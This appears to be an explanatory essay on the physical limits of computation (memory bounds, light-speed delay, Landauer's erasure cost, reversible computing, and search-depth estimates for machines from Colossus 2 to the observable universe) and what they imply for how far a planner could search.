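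A computer's size limits how much information it can store with a given amount of energy. The lowest-energy photons that fit in a box have wavelengths about as long as the box is wide, and the ultimate laptop has enough energy for more than 10⁴⁰ of them. But only a few distinct waves of that length fit inside, and photons in the same wave are indistinguishable, so adding more of them stores hardly any more information. Storing more requires many different waves, most of which must be shorter and so need more energy per photon.

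Lloyd's estimate takes this into account. He treats the laptop as a litre of pure radiation and calculates its entropy, which is proportional to E^(3/4) × V^(1/4), where V is the volume. This is only an estimate, because an exact figure would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. He counted only photons, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, but ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold. Page's general formula for hot radiation gives the same figure for the laptop, 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

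For matter that stays solid, the limits are lower still. For a block of insulating material, Bekenstein counts the heat energy but not the energy in the mass, and uses the time sound, instead of light, takes to cross the block. He says the resulting limit is at least 4 × 10⁷ times lower than the universal one, although dividing his figures gives 4 × 10⁶. Lloyd sees no physical reason why a computer could not store one bit in each atomic nucleus, which would let a kilogram of ordinary matter hold about 10²⁵ bits.

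| One kilogram, arranged as | Bits |
|---|---|
| Anything that fits in a one-litre sphere (Bekenstein bound) | 1.6 × 10⁴² |
| Radiation filling one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10²⁵ |
| A black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

### A kilogram compressed into a black hole

A one-kilogram black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly, but it comes last in the table because the bound is proportional to the radius, which is only 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. It holds 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or just under five petabytes, which would fit on a few hundred large hard disks.

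Black holes hold the most information possible for their size. A one-litre black hole would hold about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but would weigh seven times as much as the Earth. A larger machine of the same mass can hold more.

Lloyd describes how a black hole might compute. A programmer would encode the input in the matter that forms the hole and read the output from the radiation the hole emits as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation preserves information about what fell in, which Lloyd treats as plausible but unproven. He estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. It could perform as many operations per second as the ultimate laptop, but with hundreds of trillions of times less memory.

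### What a planner can and cannot store

A planner could avoid thinking ahead if it had a table listing the best action in every situation. Chess has between 10⁴⁴ and 10⁴⁵ legal positions, so even at one bit per position, a table of best moves would need at least 10⁴⁴ bits. That is about five trillion times Lloyd's estimate of the ultimate laptop's memory and about 60 times the laptop's Bekenstein bound. The laptop is fast enough to visit every entry within microseconds, so the obstacle is memory rather than speed.

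A kilogram of matter therefore cannot hold the table, but a larger machine could. At one bit per nucleus, it would need 10¹⁹ kilograms of ordinary matter, about two millionths of the Earth's mass. The table is also highly compressible, because given enough time, a short program could work out any entry from the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages. A planner without the memory to store every answer in advance can still find good moves.

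No planner, however large, can hold a model that distinguishes every possible state of a world that contains it. Suppose a planner has m bits of memory and the rest of the world has enough possible states to fill n bits. Together they have 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ possible states, but the planner alone has only 2ᵐ. Unless n is zero, the planner's memory must be the same for some different states of the world. And n is never zero, because all physical systems register information "merely by existing", as Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe*.

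The argument still allows a complete description of a very regular world. A program can print its own source code, and a short file can describe an enormous crystal without defects. Real surroundings are much less regular. A litre of room air has an entropy of about 10²⁴ bits, so the ultimate laptop's whole memory could record the exact state of about 25,000 cubic metres of air, roughly the volume of a large concert hall.

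A planner therefore must use a compressed model that treats many different states of the world as the same. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that learning also requires this grouping. A system learns what an action does by seeing similar situations again, but raw observations almost never repeat exactly. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible black-and-white images of a thousand pixels, so if all were equally likely, a system that saw ten billion of them would have practically no chance of seeing the same one twice. Real images are far from equally likely, so this calculation overstates the problem, but a system still needs to group similar observations.

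Li's claim that physics makes language and logic necessary for any intelligent system is much less convincing. Li assumes that a complex change in a system's internal state must erase correspondingly many bits, but a computer can in principle make complex changes without erasing anything. Compression also need not make a planner's predictions poor. In Li's own example, people can predict how a gas will expand without following its molecules, and planners can often manage with coarse models in the same way.

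### Signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so one side of a machine cannot respond to a result from the other side until light has had time to cross. The table compares this delay with the cycle time of a three-gigahertz processor (a third of a nanosecond) and the time the ultimate laptop takes to flip a single bit when its whole memory is in use (about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds).

| Machine | Width | Light-crossing time | Processor cycles in that time | Ultimate-laptop flips per bit in that time |
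|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-litre sphere | 12.4 cm | 0.41 nanoseconds | 1.2 | 10¹⁰ |
| Data centre, assumed 1 km wide | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 10,000 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Machine the size of the Earth | 12,742 km | 43 milliseconds | 130 million | 10¹⁸ |

Present hardware is very far from the physical limits on computing speed and memory, but the limit on signal speed already affects it. Light travels ten centimetres during one processor cycle, and signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space. A processor in a large data centre can complete more than ten thousand cycles before it receives a signal from the far side.

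Large memories also take a long time to read. Lloyd considers a computer with 10²³ bits that reads them one after another at 10¹² bits per second. Reading the whole memory once would take more than 3,000 years, so the machine needs many parts reading at the same time.

Making the machine smaller reduces the delay but also reduces its memory. By Lloyd's radiation formula, halving the ultimate laptop's radius would halve the delay and remove about 40% of its memory, while the total number of operations per second would stay the same. Cao, Chen and Li (2008) show in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* that the maximum number of operations a system can perform in the time light takes to cross it is at least of the same order as the number of bits it can store. This follows from multiplying the speed limit, 4E/h, by the crossing time, 2R/c, which gives about a seventh of the Bekenstein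 bound in bits. So when a machine runs at full speed with its memory full, each bit can flip about once or more before a signal gets across. In the one-litre laptop, each bit flips ten billion times in that period. Only a black hole has a limit of about one flip, so it is the only machine in which every part can affect every other part at each step.

A large, fast machine therefore has to divide its work into tasks that can run for a long time without exchanging data. This suits a planner choosing among thousands of possible warehouse sites, because each part of the machine can evaluate its share of the sites and report only the best one.

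Spreading work across a large machine works badly for a planner preparing for a negotiation. The planner can't work out its reply to the other side's fifth offer until it has predicted that offer, which depends on the four before it. If each step needed a signal from the far side of the machine, a planner one kilometre wide could take at most 300,000 steps per second, and one the size of the Earth fewer than 24, however fast their components were. Keeping the chain of steps in one small part of the machine avoids the delay but leaves the rest mostly idle.

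Most planning problems mix the two kinds of work. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N equal processors, the machine is faster than a single processor by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of the work must be done in sequence, running the rest in parallel can never make the whole task 100 times faster, even with a billion processors. In chess, separate processors can examine different opening moves, but a strong reply found on one line often shows that another line is not worth examining. The longer that result takes to reach the other processors, the more work they waste.

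## How heat limits computation

Packing a machine's parts closer together shortens the signal delays between them but leaves less surface for heat to escape through. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that only operations that lose information have to release heat. Lloyd recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann had wrongly speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, loses information. So does an AND gate, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because a second flip restores it.

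### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Plenio and Vitelli, in *The physics of forgetting*, explain the limit with a box containing a single molecule. A partition divides the box in half. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. They pull out the partition, which lets the molecule move through the whole box, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

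The molecule keeps hitting the piston and pushing it back. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes work of

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

where the integral runs from V/2 to V. Because the piston moves slowly, the molecule stays at the temperature of the walls and ends with the same average energy as before. All the work has therefore passed into the surroundings as heat.

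The minimum heat released by erasing a bit also follows directly from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of work would allow a perpetual-motion machine. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine that uses the same box in reverse. Someone who knows which half the molecule is in can put a piston in the empty half and let the molecule push it out, which turns kT ln 2 of the room's heat into work. They must then erase their record of where the molecule was to return the engine to its original state. If erasing the record took less work than the engine produced, they could repeat the cycle forever and run machinery on the heat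 of the room.

Some philosophers and physicists reject parts of this reasoning. *Entropy Cost of "Erasure" in Physically Irreversible Processes* (2023) objects that the molecule is always in one half or the other, so a piston that comes in quickly from the right does no work if the molecule is already on the left. That is true, but the same procedure also has to work when the molecule is on the right, and then a fast piston hits it hard. Averaged over both cases, the work is still at least kT ln 2. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025) derives the entropy cost from the fact that erasure maps many physical states onto fewer, and calls the talk of information an unproductive distraction. It disputes how the cost is explained but does not change its size.

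### The 2012 experiment

At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and for fifty years nobody could measure heat that precisely. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, floating in water. A focused laser beam attracts such a bead, so they switched the focus between two points 10,000 times a second to make two wells where the bead could rest, one for 0 and one for 1. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance.

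To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2kT over one second by reducing the laser's power. They then moved the water cell past the beam at increasing speed, so that the flow pushed the bead towards the well representing 1. Finally, they stopped the flow and raised the barrier. They followed the same procedure whichever well the bead started in. A camera tracked the bead, and the team calculated the heat from its movement and the force of the flow. They typically averaged the results over more than 600 cycles.

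Slower erasure released less heat. The average heat was roughly kT ln 2 + B/τ, where τ is the duration of the push and B is a constant, and it levelled off at the kT ln 2 limit for pushes lasting tens of seconds. Single runs sometimes released less than kT ln 2 because random collisions with water molecules helped move the bead, but the average did not fall below the limit.

The bead ended in the correct well at most 95% of the time, and imperfect erasure can release less heat. For a success rate r, the limit is

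kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

which at 95% is only 71% of kT ln 2. For this reason *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the 2012 work as a test under partial-erasure conditions. But most of the failures happened after the push, while the barrier was rising. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, found that strong pushes put the bead in the correct well every time. They did not measure the heat from moving the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the limit.

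*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that such experiments leave out the energy needed to control the wells. The laser never ran below 15 milliwatts, so in 25 seconds it emitted at least 0.4 joules, more than 10²⁰ times the heat that the team was measuring. Including this energy can only raise the total for erasure, so the limit still holds as a minimum, but nobody has built a complete memory device that runs near it.

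Landauer's principle implies that operations that lose no information can release less than kT ln 2 of heat. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that confirmed this. Moving electric charge through a resistor without erasing known information released much less heat than kT ln 2.

### Why cooling does not avoid the limit

At 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

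so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The formula contains the temperature, which suggests that a colder chip could do better. But a refrigerator then has to move the heat from the chip to the room. Moving heat Q from a chip at temperature T₁ to a room at T₂ takes work of at least Q(T₂/T₁ − 1), so the total energy is at least Q × T₂/T₁. For one erased bit, Q is kT₁ ln 2, and the total comes to

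kT₁ ln 2 × T₂/T₁ = kT₂ ln 2

The chip's temperature cancels out, and the cost is what it would have been at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more work than this.

Claims about very cold devices often omit the energy needed for refrigeration. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimate that a memory bit made from a superconducting vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, needs about five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin. That is 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature. Including refrigeration, even with an ideal refrigerator, would multiply the energy by 71, bringing it to five times the room-temperature limit. The university's claim of a million-fold advantage over ordinary computers excludes refrigeration. The estimate comes from simulations based on measurements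 of a vortex rocking back and forth, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed the final version.

A machine in deep space could release its heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvin and erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. It would need a vast surface, because a square metre at 3 kelvin radiates less than five millionths of a watt.

### From erasures to FLOP

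Forethought estimates that one FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses eight bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate results. At ten bits erased per FLOP, one joule can power at most 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Ten bits erased per FLOP is a rough guess because the number depends on the circuit. Ordinary circuits discard every intermediate result, which could erase hundreds or thousands of bits per FLOP, and more for numbers with more digits. The number could also be much lower than ten. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. If a machine works in whole numbers and keeps both inputs, it can undo this step by subtracting the product, so the step need not erase anything. Floating-point arithmetic, however, requires rounding, which loses information.

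The table compares the limit with Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule for actual chips and applies both to Colossus 2, again assuming that all 946 megawatts reach the chips.

| | FLOP per joule | Colossus 2, FLOP per second | Times better than 10¹³ FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in early 2025 | 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Limit, 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 35,000 |
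| Limit, 100 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 350,000 |
| Limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 million |

At ten erasures per FLOP, a site with Colossus 2's power supply could do in one second what the same site with early-2025 chips does in 40 days, or match that site's output on about 270 watts. Forethought's figure for chips dates from February 2025, but even if the best chips of 2026 are three times as efficient, the gap is still more than a factor of a million. The uncertainty about erasures per FLOP affects the size of the gap far more than the choice of chip does.

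Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that current types of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. Closing the remaining gap, a factor of about 17,000, would require a different technology.

### Why real machines release more heat

One reason is reliability. Heat jostles the parts of a memory device, and a bit keeps its value only if the barrier between its two states is high enough. Each extra kT of barrier multiplies the average time before an accidental flip by e, or about 2.7. For a memory of a trillion beads like the one in the 2012 experiment to have only one accidental flip a year, each barrier would have to be about 45kT high. A machine that lost that energy as heat at every switch would release about 65 times kT ln 2. Electronic parts need even higher barriers because they fluctuate much faster than a bead in water.

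To send a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire, which takes more energy the longer the wire is. A millimetre of wire on a chip typically has a capacitance of about 0.2 trillionths of a farad. At 0.7 volts, each change of its signal releases about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of heat, which is 17 million times the Landauer limit and half of Forethought's figure for the energy of one FLOP. A planner that constantly fetches data from distant memory uses this energy no matter how efficient its logic gates are.

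Faster operations also release more heat. The bead's extra heat, B/τ, doubled when the push took half as long. The bead needed tens of seconds to get near the limit, while a processor has less than a billionth of a second to switch a bit. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) lists several reasons that electronic computers release far more heat than kT, including fast switching, holding memory in one of two states, and keeping signals synchronised and at standard levels.

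In 2012 Bérut and colleagues wrote that silicon circuits used about a thousand times as much energy per logic operation as the Landauer limit, and cited predictions that circuits would reach the limit within a couple of decades. Reilly and Lloyd's figure for a modern transistor, 10⁻¹⁶ joules, is about 35,000 times the limit. The two estimates probably measure different things, but neither suggests that chips are about to reach the limit.

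### Why counting erased bits is too crude

Landauer's formula describes a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, erased by a device with unlimited time. But as Grochow and Wolpert point out in *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, running computers operate far from thermal equilibrium, so calculating the heat they produce requires the physics of systems that change quickly. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, has helped develop this theory, and two of its results are directly relevant to counting erasures.

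The first is that heat depends on whether the device suits the data. Suppose an engineer designs an eraser to waste nothing on bits that are 0 with probability q₀ and 1 with probability q₁. If the actual probabilities are p₀ and p₁, the average heat is at least

kT (−p₀ ln q₀ − p₁ ln q₁)

An eraser designed for bits that are 0 nine times in ten releases 0.33kT of heat per bit on such data, less than half of kT ln 2. If the same eraser gets bits that are 0 half the time, it releases 1.20kT per bit, nearly twice kT ln 2, so the number of bits erased does not by itself determine the heat released.

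Ordinary computing is an extreme case of this mismatch. A program's starting state fixes every later bit, so in principle the data has no entropy, but the circuit erases it as if it were random. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) compares this to letting a gas expand without doing any work and then compressing it again. Erasing a known bit creates new entropy, rather than only moving entropy from the memory to the surroundings, as erasing a truly random bit does.

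A circuit made of many separate parts can release more heat than erasing its information requires. Suppose two wires carry copies of the same random bit. Together they hold one bit of entropy, but two erasers working separately release at least 2kT ln 2 of heat. A device connected to both wires could subtract one copy from the other, which resets that wire to zero without losing information, and then erase the remaining copy, releasing as little as kT ln 2. Each gate in a chip operates only on its own inputs, so most savings of this kind are unavailable.

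Calculating the minimum heat a planning machine must give off requires knowing its circuit design and typical data, as well as the number of operations it performs. Multiplying the number of operations by kT ln 2 may give an answer that is too low for any circuit engineers would build, or too high for the best circuit that physics allows.

### Bennett's method for avoiding erasure

A computer can avoid losing information by keeping a record of every step. Landauer saw that this only postpones the problem, because the record eventually fills the memory and has to be erased. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to get rid of the record without erasing it. The computer works in three stages:

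1. It runs the program and records enough at each step to undo that step later.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This loses nothing, because subtracting the original from the copy would make the memory blank again.
3. It runs the program backwards. Each backward step uses up one entry in the record and leaves that part of the memory blank.

At the end, the machine contains only the input and the answer. In later slides, Bennett compares the method to crossing a river by laying down a row of stepping stones and then removing them.

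The extra time is modest. A computation of n steps takes about 2n steps, because it runs once forwards and once backwards. Bennett's exact figure is 4n + 4l + 5 for an answer l symbols long, because he also splits each step into two simpler ones. Memory is the bigger problem, since the record needs about n entries. A program that runs for a trillion steps needs a trillion entries, even if the original program used only a million symbols of memory.

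Bennett reduces this by dividing the job into m segments. After each segment, the machine saves its state, undoes the segment and reuses the space for the next record. If the original program needs s symbols of memory, the machine must store n/m record entries and m saved states of s symbols each. The total is smallest, at 2√(ns), when m is √(n/s). For the trillion-step program this is two billion symbols, 500 times fewer than before. To clear the saved states, the machine must then reverse the whole job, so it performs every step twice forwards and twice backwards. In 1989 Bennett published a more elaborate version that needs memory proportional only to s log n but takes longer to run.

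This matters for planning because a planner discards nearly everything it works out. Using Bennett's method, it could compare a billion plans, keep the best and undo the work on the others. It would then erase only the input and the answer when it starts a new problem. In principle, the heat it must release therefore depends on their length, not on how many plans it considered, so the energy needed for a given amount of planning can't be derived from the Landauer limit alone.

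### What reversible machines still have to pay for

A reversible program saves energy only on hardware that can also run backwards without loss. Bennett describes several kinds of such hardware. In a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, perfectly elastic billiard balls collide, and their paths carry out the calculation. It runs at full speed without releasing heat, but only if nothing outside disturbs it. Other machines tolerate heat and noise, and a few exist in nature, such as the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, which can move in either direction along the strand. Such machines release heat at each step in proportion to the force that drives them forward, so the heat per step approaches zero only as their speed does.

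If heat per step is proportional to speed, heat per second is proportional to speed squared. A chip running at half speed then uses a quarter of the power, so two of them do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, made this argument to FirstPrinciples, although she said "energy" where the correct term is power. Doing the same work with a thousandth of the power takes a thousand times as many chips, each running at a thousandth of the speed. This works only for planning that divides easily among many processors.

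Correcting errors also requires a minimum amount of energy. When noise flips a bit, the program has no record of the flip and can't undo it. The machine has to detect the error and erase it, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit of disorder. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a machine that makes one error in 10¹⁵ operations creates about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of disorder per operation. At room temperature, error correction alone would then limit it to about 7 × 10³³ operations per joule. This limit is very loose, but it rules out computing forever on a fixed supply of energy. Bennett notes that most work on the thermodynamics of computing ignores hardware errors.

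### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that recovers and reuses part of the energy in each signal. In May 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025) reported the company's claim of a 50% energy saving. In tests that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

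The two figures may describe different parts of the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River uses, the savings are 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. The adder's figure is more relevant to computing because an adder performs calculations, while capacitors only store charge.

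Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple, using only shift registers and adders, and that a second chip would focus on logic. The work was still at an early stage in 2026. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's silicon as proof of concept, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* said in September 2026 that further demonstrators had to follow. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

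A saving of 30% is small compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude. It also does not test the Landauer limit, because Ice River recovers ordinary signal energy, which chips waste in amounts far above kT ln 2. The chip does show that a working circuit can recover more energy than the recovery uses.

### Heat in the ultimate laptop

Lloyd's ultimate laptop computes reversibly, so its only unavoidable heat comes from correcting errors. He assumes that it gets rid of them as radiation from its surface, at the temperature of its memory, 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. A surface at that temperature radiates about 6.7 × 10²⁷ watts per square metre, and each discarded bit takes kT ln 2, or 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, so it can discard about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. (Lloyd prints a smaller area and a higher rate per square metre, but the two differences cancel.)

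At its full speed of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the laptop therefore overheats unless it makes fewer than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, the Sun-sized flow of energy described earlier must pass through the surface of a one-litre box. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run more slowly than the energy limit allows.

Heat restricts a cooler machine much more. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would release 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A one-litre cube at 300 kelvin radiates only about 28 watts, the heat from 10²² erasures per second. Even with a cooling system that removed a kilowatt, the machine could erase at most one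 bit per 3 × 10¹⁶ operations when running at full speed.

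## How deep a planner could search if it checked every possibility

The speed and heat limits each allow a machine some number of operations, N, in a given time. Suppose a planner has b actions to choose from at each of d steps and uses one operation to check each plan. It can check all bᵈ plans only if bᵈ is no more than N, so the greatest depth it can reach is

d = log N / log b

With ten possible actions at each step, a million operations are enough to search six steps ahead. For yes-or-no choices, the number of actions b is 2 and N operations reach a depth of log₂ N, so a million operations cover almost 20 choices.

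If each check takes C operations instead of one, the depth falls by log C / log b. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, counting one player's turn as a move. A planner that used a million operations on each chess position would search just under four moves less deeply than one that used a single operation. The planner also has to examine shorter sequences before longer ones, but with 35 options this adds only 3% to the work. The planner needs little memory because it can follow one sequence to the end, step back and try the next, storing only the current sequence and the best result so far.

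### Bremermann's argument about optimisation

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, applied his speed limit to a computer with the mass of the Earth that had run for the Earth's entire history. At 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, it could have processed at most about 10⁹³ bits if the Earth were ten billion years old. By comparison, chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, a figure he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and a grid of 100 × 100 black or white cells has some 10³⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

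The chess figure is the number of possible move sequences, and different sequences often lead to the same position. A machine that recognised every position it had already examined would need to examine at most 10⁴⁵ positions, but as we saw, even the ultimate laptop lacks the memory to store them all.

Bremermann then considered optimisation in general, where the task is to find the setting of n yes-or-no variables that gives a function its highest value. Ten variables are easy to check, but 30 have about a billion settings. He claimed that 300 variables, with about 10⁹⁰ settings, were beyond the limit even at one bit of processing per setting. By his own figures this is a slip, because the Earth-sized computer would finish in about 54 million years. The limit falls between 308 and 309 variables, so nine more would have made his example correct, because each added variable doubles the number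 of settings.

A search could try to avoid this by improving one variable at a time, roughly as evolution does, but it can get stuck. Bremermann gave a small example in which an organism has two genes, and its fitness is 1/2 with both off, 0 with only one on, and 1 with both on. If both genes start off, either single change lowers fitness, so the search stops at 1/2 unless it can change both at once. A larger problem may require changing k of the n variables at once, and when k is half of n, the number of combinations to try is again roughly 2ⁿ.

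He and a programmer, S. Salaff, tried to escape such traps by combining partial solutions, in imitation of sexual reproduction. They tested this on linear programming, minimising a linear function under linear constraints. The method came close to the answer in seconds with up to four variables, but stalled with eight.

Bremermann concluded that better methods would matter more than faster machines. For problems in principle, he wrote, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". He meant that no possible gain in speed would make much difference to a number like 10³⁰⁰⁰, though the remark would have been badly wrong as a forecast about hardware. He expected the field to need a theory of heuristics.

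### Transcomputational problems

Bremermann also coined the term "transcomputational" for problems that require processing more than 10⁹³ bits. Testing a circuit with 309 on-off inputs is an example, if the only way to test it is to try every combination of inputs.

A problem is transcomputational only relative to a method, which is the weak point of the idea. Lipton (2015), in *Transcomputational Problems*, notes that a better algorithm can make such a problem solvable, and gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. For a 200-digit number, trying every possible divisor up to the square root could take 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, which is beyond the transcomputational threshold. With a modern algorithm, an ordinary laptop can do the test in a fraction of a second. Lipton adds that people can also accept an answer close to the best one, or solve only cases with a helpful structure.

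Exhaustive search also stops being useful far below Bremermann's threshold. Lipton retells a story about Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose first program was meant to find a route that takes a knight to every square of a chessboard. Just before running it, Wozniak realised that trying all the knight's moves would take about 10²⁵ years. Even at a billion steps per second, that is only 3 × 10⁴¹ steps, more than 50 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

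### Lloyd's count for the whole universe

Lloyd extended the calculation from the Earth to all the matter in the observable universe. Light has had a time t, the age of the universe, to reach us, so the region we can have learned anything about has a volume of roughly (ct)³. Multiplying by the density of matter, ρ, and by c² gives its energy. Dividing by ħ gives the maximum number of operations per second, up to a small factor, and multiplying by t gives the total:

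N ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

This is the most operations a computer made of all that matter could have performed by now, and the fewest a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history accurately. Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed at most 2 × 10³¹ operations. Colossus 2, at perhaps 10²⁶ elementary operations per second, would match that in a little over two days.

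Lloyd ignores constant factors, so the exponent is approximate. His round values for density and age give 2 × 10¹¹⁹. He also derives a simpler formula, (t/t_P)², which gives 3 × 10¹²¹. Here t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. *The Observer World* (2026) puts the total at 10¹²¹, although the energy and age it uses give 1.3 × 10¹²⁰. These differences matter little for planning, because the factor of 150 between Lloyd's two formulas adds only about 1.4 moves to the depth of a chess search.

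### The depth each machine could reach

A later estimate from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, up from the 946 used so far. It also gives the site the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip. *Largest AI Data Center* counts an H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, so the site can perform about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. This is about a third of the earlier estimate, which used Forethought's more generous figure for chips.

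Newer chips are faster. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site full of its Vera Rubin systems performs 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second when training with 4-bit numbers. At the same efficiency, a site with as much power as Colossus 2 would perform 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.

In the table, checking one position takes one operation. An operation is one FLOP for real chips and one bit erased at room temperature for the Landauer limit.

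| Machine and running time | Operations | Moves, 35 options each | Yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 with its present chips, one year | 9.2 × 10²⁸ | 18.8 | 96.2 |
| Colossus 2 with Vera Rubin chips, one year | 5.5 × 10²⁹ | 19.3 | 98.8 |
| Colossus 2 at the Landauer limit, one year | 1.4 × 10³⁷ | 24.1 | 123.4 |
| Ultimate laptop, one year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 37.7 | 193.4 |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer, ten billion years | 10⁹³ | 60.2 | 308.9 |
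| All matter in the observable universe, so far | 10¹²⁰ | 77.7 | 398.6 |

The universe has performed about 10⁹¹ times as many operations as Colossus 2 does in a year, enough to search 59 moves deeper. For a manager who makes one yes-or-no decision a day, Colossus 2 could check every plan for the next 96 days. Checking every plan for a full year would take 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹ operations, far more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could perform, but less than a ten-billionth of what the universe has performed so far.

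Each extra move multiplies the work by 35. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, searching one move deeper would take three years of growth. If the power supply stayed the same and only the chips improved, it would take more than ten years at the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI expects to open by 2028, would use 2,263 megawatts. With the same chips as Colossus 2, the extra power would deepen the search by less than a fifth of a move.

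Because depth depends on the logarithm of N, errors in the hardware assumptions also change it little. NVIDIA's highest figure for a Vera Rubin site, for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros, is 12.5 times its figure for 16-bit numbers, which changes the depth by 0.7 of a move. Data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity, which reduces the depth by less than 0.2 of a move. Even a machine a million times faster than the ultimate laptop's speed limit would search fewer than four moves deeper.

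Search depth is much more sensitive to the branching factor than to computing power. If Colossus 2 considered only six options per move instead of 35, it could look 37 moves ahead, almost as far as the ultimate laptop can with all 35. Correctly ruling out the other 29 options at each move would therefore add almost as much depth as increasing computing power by 29 orders of magnitude.

The depth is also measured in steps, which have no fixed duration. In chess a step is one turn, but for a company it could be opening a factory, and 19 such steps might cover a decade.

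### What quantum search changes

Lipton notes that Bremermann left out quantum computing. In 1996 Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, found a quantum algorithm that can pick out one good plan among N with about √N checks.

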